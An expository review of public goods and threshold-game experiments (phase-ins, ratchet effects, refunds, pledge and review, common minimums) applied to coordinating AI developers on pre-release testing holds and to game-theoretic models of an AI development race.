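In an earlier experiment, also titled *One Step at a Time* (2008), Ye, Nikolov, Casaburi and Asher raised the target for a whole group. Each of four players received 25 points per period and chose how much to contribute. If the total reached the target, each player got back 1.6 times the average contribution. Otherwise, they lost what they had contributed.

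This experiment allowed free-riding at most thresholds, unlike the later one with all-or-nothing stakes. At a threshold of 60, if four players gave 15 each, they would each end with 34 points. If three gave 20 each and the fourth gave nothing, the three would each end with 29 and the free rider with 49.

Everyone played three stages of ten periods, with a new group each time. In one stage the threshold rose from 10 to 100, in another it fell from 100 to 10, and in the third it stayed at 55. The order varied, and players knew the schedule for each stage before it began.

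At a threshold of 60, groups on the rising schedule succeeded nearly 60% of the time, compared with 10% for groups on the falling one. Rising groups also succeeded more often at 50 and 70, but there was little difference at the highest thresholds. After the sixth period, players on the rising schedule began to lose money on thresholds they missed, and by the last two periods they had learned to keep more of their points.

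The large gap at 60 may reflect the harm from starting too high more than the benefit of starting low. In the first stage, before players had tried any other schedule, groups on the rising schedule earned the same at 50 and 60 as those facing a constant threshold of 55. Groups on the falling schedule earned much less, after a series of early failures. This counts against starting with a target the group can't meet, but it doesn't show that steps beat a constant target the group can meet. No group faced a high threshold in every period, so the experiment also can't show whether steps would do better than a demanding threshold from the start.

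Distrust may explain failure at the highest threshold better than free-riding can. At that threshold of 100 points, all four players had to contribute everything, and each would then have earned 40 points instead of 25. Nobody could profit by leaving the others to contribute, because the group would lose its return if it fell even one point short.

As in the later experiment, players who started with the rising schedule carried some of their optimism into new groups, where it faded. In the first three periods with a constant threshold, they gave more than players who had started with the falling schedule, and the difference was about half the average contribution.

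### When a sudden change works better

The clearest evidence against going slowly comes from *How to subsidize contributions to public goods* (2015), an experiment in which Offerman and van der Veen compared a very slow increase in a subsidy for contributing with a very steep one. When the subsidy rose to an intermediate level, contributions responded only modestly, whether the increase was slow or steep. When it rose to a substantial level, the steep increase had a strong effect and the slow increase only a modest one.

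Offerman and van der Veen's subsidy changed the cost of cooperating, whereas the experiments with rising stakes and thresholds changed how much cooperation the group needed. Ye and colleagues stress this difference in *One Step at a Time*. A higher stake in their game raised both the cost and the benefit of contributing, while the subsidy lowered the cost and left the benefit of the public good unchanged. They also note that the subsidy experiment tried to revive cooperation after it had failed, whereas their own groups started from nothing.

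The earlier failure may matter a great deal. Conditional cooperators who have watched others stop contributing have little reason to start again for a slightly larger subsidy, especially if they expect others to ignore it too. A large, sudden subsidy gives everyone a reason to contribute and to expect that others will. This is only a plausible explanation, but it would fit the weak response to gradual increases.

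For developers, the nearest equivalent to a subsidy is anything that makes compliance cheaper or breaches more expensive, such as public money for testing or a fine for releasing early. If developers have already broken a voluntary standard, the experiment suggests introducing a large incentive all at once. That doesn't mean the testing requirement should also be raised all at once, since doing so makes compliance harder.

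How quickly a fine can safely rise also depends on how quickly the requirement rises. In the prisoner's dilemma from the four-developer example, releasing early gains a developer 1 point when the required hold is 30 days. If the full hold applies from the start but the fine begins at 0.25 points and rises by 0.25 a year, cheating stays profitable for three years. If the hold instead starts at 5 days and rises by 5 days a year, cheating gains only a sixth of a point in the first year, and the same rising fine is enough to deter it every year. This assumes that developers respond to small changes in their payoffs, but the players facing the slowly rising subsidy responded only modestly.

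## Do members hold back early if they know the standard will rise?

Members hold back early if their own effort determines how far the standard rises. In two experiments, players who knew they could never reduce their contributions gave much less at first than other players, and their later increases at best made up for the slow start. A schedule that doesn't depend on developers' effort should avoid this problem, although developers may still lobby to delay it.

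### How good performance becomes a burden

Developers may hold back now if their present effort will set the minimum demanded of them later. This is called the ratchet effect. For example, a regulator might require 5 days of testing and plan to raise the minimum, but not know how much testing developers can manage. If a developer tests its first model for 20 days, the regulator concludes that 20 days is manageable and makes it the minimum for that developer's later models. A developer that expects this will test its first model for only 5 days.

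Suppose a developer gains 3 points by testing its first model for 20 days instead of 5, perhaps because the model is unusual and a failure would be embarrassing. Its next four models are more routine, and it would lose 2 points on each by testing for 20 days instead of 5. If the first test doesn't affect later requirements, the developer tests the first model for 20 days. If a 20-day test would become the minimum for the next four models, the developer would gain 3 points and lose 8, so it tests the first model for only 5 days. The public gets 15 fewer days of testing, and the regulator never learns that 20 days was possible.

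Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, trace this idea, known as the ratchet effect, to a 1957 book by Joseph Berliner about Soviet factory managers. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval describe the same problem in employment: an employer learns from a worker's early effort and later uses that information against the worker, and no enforceable long-term contract prevents it. Competition in the labour market nearly eliminated the effect in their experiment. That may not help AI developers much, since a company can't easily switch regulators.

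There is also some evidence from industry. Under Japan's Top Runner programme, televisions sold in a future target year had to be at least as energy efficient as the best one sold in the base year. According to Gallier and Sturm's summary, *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* (Amano and Ohashi, 2018) found that manufacturers held back on efficiency so that they could keep selling less efficient sets. In Michaelis and Ziesemer's (2015) model of two competing firms, both similarly offer less efficient products before the regulator sets the standard, but the effect reverses afterwards, so total energy use doesn't change.

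According to *Japan's Top Runner Programme*, manufacturers have consistently met or exceeded their targets. But this doesn't rule out a ratchet effect, because manufacturers that hold back give themselves easier targets to meet.

### When contributions can't fall

Gallier and Sturm tested the ratchet effect in a public goods game with 340 participants in 85 fixed groups of four. Each group played five separate games of five periods. In each period, players received 100 tokens, chose how many to give to the group, and then saw what each member had given. A selfish player would earn the most by giving 15 tokens per period, but the group would earn the most if everyone gave 90.

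Some groups could freely choose how much to give in every period. In others, players had to give at least as much as in the previous period, or strictly more. Gallier and Sturm measured cooperation on a scale where 0% means giving 15 tokens and 100% means giving 90.

| Rule | Cooperation in period 1 | Cooperation in period 5 | Average group total per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 49.4% | 28.7% | 897 tokens |
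| Contributions can't fall | 11.3% | 32.3% | 635 tokens |
| Contributions must rise | 10.1% | 30.3% | 604 tokens |

Under the free-choice rule, players gave about 52 tokens in the first period, compared with 23 under the other two rules. Later increases under those two rules didn't make up for the low start, and the total given was about 30% lower under both than under free choice.

Five periods may be too few to judge a standard meant to last for years. The groups whose contributions couldn't fall gained on the free-choice groups by about 10 percentage points per period and were slightly ahead by the end. At that pace, their total contributions would have caught up in the ninth period. That estimate is probably optimistic, because free-choice contributions tend to drop when players know the end is near, and players who are trying to match their partners' contributions stop raising their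 own once they are level.

### The fear of being stuck

The rules discouraged people who might have given more in the hope that others would follow. These results don't come from regulators learning what people can do, since all the players were identical and knew the rules. In theory, a selfish player would give 15 tokens per period under either of the first two rules, and would start at 13 and rise to 17 under the third.

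A player who gives 52 tokens instead of 15 earns about 27 points less that period if the others don't respond. With free choice, the player can go back to 15 in the next period. If contributions can't fall, the player must keep giving at least 52 and loses about 137 points over the five periods, compared with the 947.5 points a player would earn if everyone gave 15. Starting at 23 under the same rule risks losing only about 6 points.

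The players' behaviour fits this explanation. Under the two restrictive rules, people who had given more than their partners in one game cooperated 7 to 9 percentage points less in the next than people who hadn't. With free choice, the difference was less than 1 point and not statistically significant. The effect faded in later games. But cooperation in the first period of the first game was already lower under the restrictive rules, at about 22% compared with 57% with free choice, so players seem to have foreseen the risk of being exploited before it happened to anyone.

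A developer that holds its first model for 20 days could face two problems at once. It may show the regulator that it can manage 20 days, and it can't go back to 5 days if its rivals ignore its example.

Gallier and Sturm had the Paris Agreement on climate change in mind. Each country chooses its own pledge to cut emissions, and every five years it must submit a new one that goes further than the last. An ambitious first pledge therefore raises a country's own later obligations without raising anyone else's. The experiment enforced its rules perfectly, whereas countries can miss their pledges or leave the agreement.

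### Choosing a minimum for everyone

One remedy is to make the early commitment apply to the whole group. In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) added a step before the first period of the same game. Each player proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became the minimum for all four. After that, nobody could reduce their contributions.

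With a binding minimum, even a selfish player has no reason to propose less than 90. Raising the minimum by one token makes all four players give another token, which earns each of them 4 points. Until contributions reach 90, each player gives up less than 4 points by contributing that token. Proposing 90 is also safe, because if someone else proposes 20, the minimum is only 20.

Cooperation averaged 49.3% in groups with a binding minimum, compared with 24.5% in groups that had only the rule against reductions. Free-choice groups averaged about 38%, but the difference between them and the binding-minimum groups is less certain (p = 0.095). When the minimum was only a recommendation, cooperation averaged about 34%, which was not significantly higher than with the rule against reductions alone.

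The binding and recommended minimums started at similar levels, well short of 90 tokens. Players with a binding minimum learned to propose more, and by the third game their average minimum was about 40% of the way from 15 to 90. Some players ignored the recommended minimum. For each member who fell short, the group chose a minimum about 8 percentage points lower in the next game, mainly because players who had initially complied lowered their proposals. By the last game, players in these groups were giving less than the minimum they had just agreed on.

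This evidence has two limits. Alt and colleagues took 57 of the 76 groups without a collective minimum from the earlier experiment, and the 19 new groups don't show a significant ratchet effect by themselves. Every group with a collective minimum also had the rule against reductions, so the experiment can't show whether a binding minimum would work better without it.

Four developers could use the same method. If they proposed holds of 10, 20, 25 and 30 days, all four would have to hold their models for at least 10 days. No developer would have to do more than it had proposed, and each would know that its rivals would also hold for at least 10 days. But the players in the experiment all had the same costs and benefits. A developer that loses much more than the others from each day of delay might propose 5 days, even if the rule bound everyone. The other three would then have to accept 5 days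 or voluntarily hold their models for longer.

### Smaller commitments, made more often

The fear of being stuck also depends on how much a player must commit at once. *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) tested this with 368 participants in 92 groups of four. Players received 100 tokens in each of five rounds. Every token a player contributed paid each group member half a token, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

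Some groups made one decision per round, and others made five. With five decisions, players could add to their contribution each time but could not take anything back during the round. In half of all groups, players also had to give at least as much in each round as in the one before.

| Rule between rounds | Decisions per round | Tokens given in round 1 | Tokens given in round 5 | Average over all rounds |
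|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 1 | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| Contributions can't fall | 1 | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Free choice | 5 | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Contributions can't fall | 5 | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

Players again started lower when they couldn't reduce their contributions later. This time, though, they raised them enough to roughly make up for the low start, and the rule made no significant difference to the average contribution. So it seems fairly clear that such a rule makes people start cautiously, but less clear that it reduces total contributions.

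Gallier and colleagues also simulated groups in which half the players gave nothing and half were conditional cooperators. Simulated groups whose contributions couldn't fall matched the free-choice total when they started at about 41% of the free-choice level. The real groups with one decision per round started at 45%, which is consistent with their nearly equal totals.

Letting players make five decisions per round instead of one roughly doubled contributions under both rules. In the free-choice groups, players gave an average of only 17.7 tokens in a round's first decision, then added more as the others did. This kept large gaps from opening between members. Large gaps reduce contributions because people react more strongly to being exploited than to exploiting others. In the free-choice groups with one decision per round, players who had given more than their partners cut their next contribution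 by about 17 tokens, while those who had given less raised theirs by only about 6.

Irreversible commitments can therefore work if each one is small and everyone can respond before the next. A cautious developer would be safer extending its hold a few days at a time alongside its rivals than promising 30 days at the start, because it could not promise less for its next model.

### Why other gradual schedules worked

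These results don't contradict the earlier experiments in which gradual schedules helped, because the schedules worked in different ways.

| Experiment | What set the path | What players knew in advance | Did a player's effort raise their own later minimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, gradual stakes | The researchers | Only the current stake | No | More success than a full start |
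| Kamijo and colleagues, automatic steps | The researchers | The whole path | No | No better than a constant cap |
| Kamijo and colleagues, steps after success | The group's success | The rule | No, success raised everyone's maximum | More effort than a constant cap |
| Kurzban and colleagues, one-way contributions | Each player's choices within a round | The rule | Only until the 90-second round ended | Contributions stayed fairly stable |
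| Gallier and Sturm, contributions can't fall | Each player's previous contribution | The rule | Yes, for the rest of the game | Lower start and lower total |

Kamijo and colleagues' results with automatic increases suggest that knowing the standard will rise isn't enough to make people hold back. Tying increases to performance isn't always harmful either. When a group's success raised the cap, players could earn more together, but nobody had to give more. In Gallier and Sturm's game, a generous player took on a higher minimum alone, while the others could still give little.

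This explanation is an inference, because none of these experiments compares a fixed rising minimum with a performance-based one in the same game. The experiments also differ in whether players could gain by free-riding, which they could not do in the two games with rising stakes and caps.

### Fixing the path in advance

If the explanation is right, a regulator should publish the full schedule of requirements at the start and not change it in response to what any developer does. Under a fixed phase-in from 5 to 30 days, the developer that wanted to test its first model for 20 days could do so and keep its 3 points, because its later requirements would be the same either way. It would also know that its rivals would have to meet the same rising minimum.

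A fixed schedule gives developers less reason to hold back only if they believe the regulator will keep to it. If they suspect that the regulator will jump to 20 days after seeing one company manage it, they have the same reason to hold back as before. Writing the dates and levels into law would make the schedule more believable, though a legislature could still change them.

The drawback of fixing the path in advance is that the regulator can't use what it learns. If testing becomes much cheaper, a path fixed years earlier may require too little. As a compromise, the regulator could base later increases on the average amount of testing across all developers, which would weaken the link between one company's effort and its own future burden. With four developers, 15 extra days of testing by one of them would raise the average by only 3.75 days. Using independent estimates of testing costs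 would weaken the link further.

A fixed path also gives developers a date they can lobby to postpone. Delaying the move from 25 to 30 days would save all of them money, so they could campaign for it together. Japan's experience suggests that industry influence can be as damaging as the ratchet effect. Japan introduced efficiency standards in 1980, but according to *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*, the government seldom revised them and set them mostly by negotiating with industry, so they produced too little improvement. In 1999, the government replaced them with Top Runner, the programme that gave television makers a reason to hold back.

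## How high can a target be set before compliance falls?

A group may fail to meet the final target however gradually the standard is phased in. In experiments, groups fail more often as the target rises, mainly because each member loses more if the others fall short. Refunds, larger rewards and commitments that bind everyone help groups meet higher targets. A group's compliance with an easy target is poor evidence of how well it would comply with a hard one.

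### What a higher target does to each member

Suppose four developers each have 10 points and want to fund a joint testing laboratory. If their contributions reach the target, the laboratory opens and each developer gains 10 points. Otherwise it doesn't open and they lose what they contributed. They agree to pay equal shares, and the laboratory can't open unless all four pay.

If p is the chance that the other three pay, a developer whose share is c points gains on average by paying when 10p ≥ c.

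| Target | Each developer's share | Required chance that the other three all pay | Required confidence in each of them, if they decide independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 30% | 67% |
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 79% |
| 32 | 8 | 80% | 93% |

The required chance rises partly because the laboratory becomes a worse bargain. At a target of 32, each developer gives up 8 points to gain 10. But even if the benefit grew enough to leave each developer 5 points better off at every target, the required chance would still rise, from 38% to 50% to 62%. In Ye and colleagues' game with rising stakes, it stayed at one half only because the reward grew in proportion to the stake.

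A higher target can still be worth the extra risk. Suppose the developers reached a target of 12 points nine times in ten, 20 points six times in ten and 32 points one time in four. The laboratory would then receive 10.8, 12 and 8 points on average. With these invented success rates, the middle target would raise the most usable money, even though it would fail four times in ten.

Setting a high testing requirement is less risky, because 25 days of testing will find some problems even if the standard requires 30. The greater danger is that the other developers see the shortfall and cut their own testing.

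### Success rates in threshold games

*Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2010) reports that groups in threshold public goods games typically reach their target 40% to 60% of the time. *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) found that the height of the target matters in groups of ten. Each player received 10 tokens per period and could give any amount. The target was 25, 50 or 75 tokens, and in some sessions players got their contributions back if the group missed it.

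Cadsby and Maynes also varied the reward for success. Each session below lasted 25 periods, and a player who contributed an equal share of the threshold would net 15 tokens if the group succeeded.

| Threshold | Refund after failure | Average total contribution | Successful periods out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | No | 27.2 | 16 |
| 50 (two groups) | No | 47.0 and 28.2 | 9 and 1 |
| 75 | No | 45.1 | 0 |
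| 50 | Yes | 48.5 | 11 |
| 75 | Yes | 71.5 | 10 |

Without refunds, the group with the highest threshold gave about two thirds more than the group with the lowest, but it never reached its threshold and so lost everything it gave.

Each row describes only one or two groups, but the pattern holds across more sessions. Higher thresholds significantly reduced the number of successes in the last five periods across 22 sessions without refunds, but made no significant difference across 11 sessions with refunds.

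Refunds help because players no longer lose money when others give too little. With a threshold of 50 and a small reward, two groups without refunds gave about 11 tokens on average and never succeeded. A group with refunds gave 47 and succeeded seven times. Some of its members still tried to get away with giving less, but the others could safely keep contributing.

Developers could copy this by holding their laboratory payments in a shared account until they have raised the full budget, or by signing a standard that takes effect only once all four have signed. They can't do the same for a delayed release, because a developer that holds its model for 30 days can't recover that time if a rival releases early.

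Larger rewards also make higher targets achievable. In Cadsby and Maynes's experiment, with a threshold of 50 and no refunds, neither group succeeded when the reward was 7.5 tokens per player. When the reward was 40, the two groups succeeded 9 and 15 times.

A target that requires nearly all of the members' money can be easier to meet than a moderate one, at least when contributions are refunded if the group falls short. Alberti and Cartwright tested this with 120 people in groups of five. Groups succeeded more often when members had to give either a little of their money or almost all of it than when they had to give an intermediate share. With an intermediate target, contributing costs enough to make free-riding tempting, and players can hope that the others will cover for them. They can't hope for this when the group needs almost everyone's full contribution. Without refunds, though, contributing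 is very risky when the group needs everyone.

People can also do more with a target than without one. Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf (2021), in *Steady steps versus sudden shifts*, had groups of three play the owners of companies beside a lake. Players could either pay to process their pollution tokens cleanly or dump them in the lake. In one version, every dumped token did the same damage. In the other, the group paid a large penalty only if it dumped more than half of its tokens. Players polluted less in the version with the limit.

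Kas and colleagues deliberately chose a limit that required more cooperation than people usually give. Cooperation averaged about 38% in earlier games without a target, and staying within the limit took 50%. They argue that a target below people's usual effort could make generous members do less, while a very demanding one would leave too little benefit to justify the effort. They tested only one level, so the experiment can't show how high a target can be set before compliance falls.

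### Milestones on the way to a fixed target

A distant target might be easier to reach with a milestone along the way. In an experiment on climate cooperation, 57 groups of six had ten rounds to collect €120. If a group fell short, its members had a 90% chance of losing a separate sum that stood for property at risk from climate change. Rich players had €40 to spend and €60 at risk, while poor players had €20 to spend and €30 at risk. Reaching €120 took half of the spending money in an all-rich group, two thirds in an evenly mixed group and all of it in an all-poor group.

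About half of the groups also had to collect €60 by the end of round 5. In each remaining round, groups that missed this milestone had a 20% chance of losing a tenth of their money.

The milestone clearly increased early effort. All the rich groups, nearly all the mixed groups and about 60% of the poor groups met it. In mixed groups, rich players made up for what poor players didn't give, but only when there was a milestone.

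The milestone had a much weaker effect on whether groups reached the final target. Every rich group reached €120 with or without the milestone, and so did roughly six in ten mixed groups. None of the eight poor groups without a milestone reached €120, compared with three of the nine that had one. That difference could easily be luck, because even if the milestone had no effect, there is about a one-in-eight chance that all three successes would be in groups that had it.

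Contributions peaked in round 5 and then dropped. They recovered in the rich and mixed groups but stayed low in the poor groups, which had little left to give. Similarly, a fine for missing an early testing deadline might get developers to start sooner, but it wouldn't make the final requirement cheaper for those that can barely afford it.

### Ambitious pledges, ordinary contributions

Some agreements, such as the Paris Agreement on climate change, let members choose their own targets and rely on criticism from the others to keep those targets high. This is called pledge and review. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested it with 195 students in groups of five.

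Each player had five cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Everyone did best if all five players contributed all their chips, but contributing an expensive chip cost a player more than they gained from it.

Players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. They then made non-binding pledges of individual amounts and contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end.

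The reviews affected players' promises more than their contributions. The average proposed target was 79 chips without a review, and about 13 chips higher when players expected one after the pledges or at the end. Pledges rose too, largely because they followed the targets. But contributions didn't rise significantly in any version. The largest increase was 19%, with a review at the end (p = 0.112). If that increase was real, it was important, because it cut the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%.

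Successful groups stood out more for their early contributions than for their targets. Groups that gave at least 75 chips had an average target of 94 and contributed 12.6 chips per player in the first stage, while groups that gave 50 or fewer had an average target of 85 and contributed 5.8 chips per player in that stage. Players seem to have understood this, since the grades they gave between the two stages depended on contributions, not pledges. Similarly, a developer's handling of its first model under a 30-day standard would be better evidence of whether it will comply later than its promise to follow the standard.

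Players in this experiment lost no money for bad grades and played for money only once. A review could affect developers more, because their customers, investors and regulators might react to a bad one.

### One commitment for everyone

Pledges can achieve more when raising your own pledge also raises everyone else's. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three ways of negotiating contributions. The players in each group of four had unequal resources, and each could refuse to take part.

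In the first version, players committed only themselves. In another, they had to agree unanimously on a package that set a separate amount for each player. In the last, everyone proposed a single minimum for all players and the lowest proposal applied, much as in Alt and colleagues' experiment. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the level that was best for the group.

| What players negotiated | Binding commitments | Non-binding commitments |
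|---|---|---|
| Their own contributions | 45% | 34% |
| A tailored package | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 52% |

Only 43% of negotiations over tailored packages ended in a binding agreement. Players who committed only themselves avoided this problem but had little reason to promise much. In a further test with identical players, tailored packages did as well as a single minimum, probably because equal shares were an obvious package to agree on.

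Enforcement also reduced promises more when players committed only themselves than when one minimum applied to everyone. Players who committed only themselves promised 65% of the best level if the promise was non-binding and 40% if it was binding. With one minimum for everyone, the figures were 78% and 73%. Developers might likewise pledge less if regulators fined them for breaking pledges they had chosen themselves. They would have less reason to do so if the same 30-day hold bound all their rivals.

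The least willing participant sets a common minimum, so Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that a few major countries might agree on a carbon price first and bring in the rest later with rewards and trade penalties. Their experiment provides little evidence about whether such an agreement would last, because players joined new groups after every round.

### When a compulsory floor displaces voluntary effort

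A regulator could avoid negotiation by imposing a low minimum and hoping that developers will do more, but some of the compulsory effort may replace what people would have done anyway. For example, someone who wants to give 10 tokens and has to give 6 can add 4, giving the same total as they would without the rule.

In a 1993 experiment by James Andreoni, players gave about 7 fewer tokens voluntarily for every 10 they had to give, so the total rose by only about 3, according to *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* (Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt, 2014).

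Keser and colleagues tested whether the design of the minimum matters. In each group of four, one player had 10 tokens per round, two had 15 and one had 20. The three minimums they tested each required 24 tokens in total from the group, less than groups gave voluntarily.

| Minimum for players with 10, 15 and 20 tokens | Average group contribution, rounds 1 to 20 | Share of the minimum displaced |
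|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | |
| 6, 6 and 6 | 38.7 | 90% |
| 4, 6 and 8 | 40.2 | 84% |
| 2, 6 and 10 | 44.7 | 65% |

Only the minimum set at a larger share for richer players raised contributions significantly above those in groups with no minimum. Players seem to have treated the minimums as a guide to how much each should give, since richer players gave a larger share of their tokens under this rule and a smaller share when everyone had the same minimum.

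A minimum is more valuable when voluntary effort collapses. In the last five rounds, contributions dropped sharply in the groups without a minimum, while the groups with one could not contribute fewer than 24 tokens.

Suppose four developers would voluntarily test their next models for 0, 5, 15 and 20 days, or 40 days in all. A 5-day minimum raises the total to 45 if the more careful developers carry on as before. If they treat 5 days as all that anyone expects of them, the total falls to 20. In Keser and colleagues' experiment, average contributions didn't fall below the voluntary level, but the minimums added much less than 24 tokens. A 30-day minimum is more than any of the four would do alone, so it couldn't displace voluntary testing. If everyone complied, the total would be 120 days.

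Raising a low minimum later may also revive effort. Keser and colleagues describe an experiment by Galbiati and Vertova in which players could ignore a stated minimum but faced random checks with small penalties and rewards. An unexpected increase in the minimum restarted cooperation, while a decrease didn't make cooperation decline faster.

### High compliance with an easy agreement

If four developers already hold their models for testing for 6, 8, 10 and 12 days, all four will comply with a 5-day standard without doing any more testing. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued similarly that many treaties ask for little more than countries would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because countries usually obey treaties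 even when penalties are weak. Downs and colleagues defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it. Members generally gain more by cheating on a deep agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement.

Those who favour shallow agreements reply that an easy start can build what a deeper agreement will need, such as shared measurements, regular meetings and experienced inspectors. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no specific cuts in harmful chemicals, but the 1987 Montreal Protocol did. This doesn't prove that the first treaty made the second possible, because scientists also reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. But an easy first step could be useful preparation even if its compliance record is uninformative.

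The record is uninformative because groups with very different limits can produce the same one. In one group of four developers, for example, the longest holds the members would accept might be 6, 8, 10 and 12 days. In another, they might be 30, 35, 40 and 60 days. Both groups would comply perfectly with a 5-day standard, but at 30 days nobody in the first group would comply and everybody in the second would. Several more years of perfect compliance at 5 days would not help a regulator tell the groups apart, but raising the requirement to 15 days would.

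## How does competition between AI developers change the answer?

Competition weakens the main protection of starting with light requirements, which is that a developer loses little if another breaks them. If the first developer to finish takes most of the reward, breaking even an easy requirement can win the race. A light start still helps if a lead of a few days rarely decides the winner, or if it brings in a developer that would otherwise stay out.

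### When would a developer rather wait?

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that whether developers are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. It imagines two sides that can either build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gains W if it can control the result and loses D if it can't. If p is the chance of losing control, building alone is worse than pausing when

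(1 − p)W < pD,

which means that p must be above W/(W + D).

Each side would rather pause, as long as the other does, if the probability of catastrophe is above a threshold. That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Just above the threshold, though, each side still needs a lot of trust in the other. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, losing to a rival that controls its AI is as bad as winning is good, and the two sides are equally likely to win if both build. At a 12% risk of catastrophe, a side should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that the other will. At a 20% risk, it needs to be only 44% sure.

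The two sides may also disagree about the risk. With these payoffs, a developer that puts the risk at 5% would race even if its rival put it at 20% and would gladly pause. One reader of the post objected that decision-makers might value winning much more than the argument assumes, because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. A 30-day hold is a smaller step than a pause and removes only part of the risk, so a developer has to weigh that reduction against the head start it would gain by skipping the hold.

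### A race with one prize

A head start is worth the most when the winner takes everything. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study such a race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a model that some of them had introduced a year earlier. In each round, two teams choose whether to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and moves a team forward one step, while unsafe work moves it s steps (s > 1). The team that finishes first takes the whole prize, and teams that finish together split it. A winner that worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

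In the main example, the prize is 10,000 points, the race takes 100 rounds at the safe speed, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. The teams also share 4 points of sales per round in proportion to their speed, and safe work costs 1 point per round.

Suppose unsafe work brings a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams work safely, each gets 50 points per round from its half of the prize and 2 from sales, minus 1 for safety work, for a total of 51. If only one works unsafely, it finishes in two thirds of the time and wins the whole prize, which is then worth 150 points per round. With 2.4 points from sales and a 50% chance of losing everything, it averages 76.2. Its safe rival gets 1.6 points from sales and loses 1 for safety work, which leaves 0.6. If both work unsafely, each averages 38.5.

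At this level of risk, the teams are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. The same formulas give different answers at other levels.

| Chance of disaster from unsafe work | Each team's points if both work safely | Points for working unsafely against a safe rival | Each team's points if both work unsafely | Trust needed to make safe work worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121.9 | 61.6 | No amount is enough |
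| 50% | 51 | 76.2 | 38.5 | No amount is enough |
| 70% | 51 | 45.7 | 23.1 | 81% |
| 80% | 51 | 30.5 | 15.4 | 42% |

Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whoever is doing better. Unsafe work then spreads unless the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, the teams also earn more when both work unsafely. Between about 33% and 78%, both teams would do better if they worked safely, but competition favors unsafe work. The 70% case falls in this range. Two safe teams have no reason to switch, but a team that is only half sure its rival will work safely does.

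These comparisons include only the teams' own earnings, so an unsafe race ranks as the better outcome in the model at a 20% chance of disaster. A regulator that also counted harm to the public would prefer safe work even if the chance of disaster were much lower.

### When an easy rule is tempting to break

In the four-developer example, cutting the hold from 30 days to 5 shrank the gain from cheating to a sixth. The gain doesn't shrink this way in a race where any lead wins the whole prize. Suppose that skipping an easy requirement makes a team only 1.1 times as fast and brings a 15% chance of disaster. Han and colleagues' formulas then give 51 points if both teams comply, 95.3 to a team that cheats on a compliant rival, and 0.9 to the rival. Cheating earns more points than it did at the higher speed and a 50% risk, because the team still wins the race with the smaller breach and is less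 likely to end in disaster.

In practice, which developer finishes first depends on luck as well as speed. Suppose two developers would finish up to 100 days apart in either direction, with every gap equally likely. Skipping a 5-day hold raises a developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 52.5%, and skipping a 30-day hold raises it to 65%, so the gain from skipping the shorter hold is again a sixth as large. Starting with a light standard therefore limits the temptation to cheat if release dates are hard to predict, but does much less if developers are almost tied.

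Retaliation is also less useful in a race with one large prize. In Han, Pereira and colleagues' *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), adding teams that start safely and then copy their rival's last move didn't make safe work more common. A team that cheats first can keep its lead even if its rival copies it from then on. Retaliation would matter more if developers expected many separate races, with a new prize for each model.

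### Racing for money

People in an experimental race took more risks than was good for them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants played rival technology companies. In every round, each chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also immediately earned them more. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one earned 0.6.

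The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development.

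The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Expected earnings if both always choose safe | Expected earnings if both always choose unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 units | 61.2 units |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 units | 27.2 units |
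| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 units | 6.8 units |

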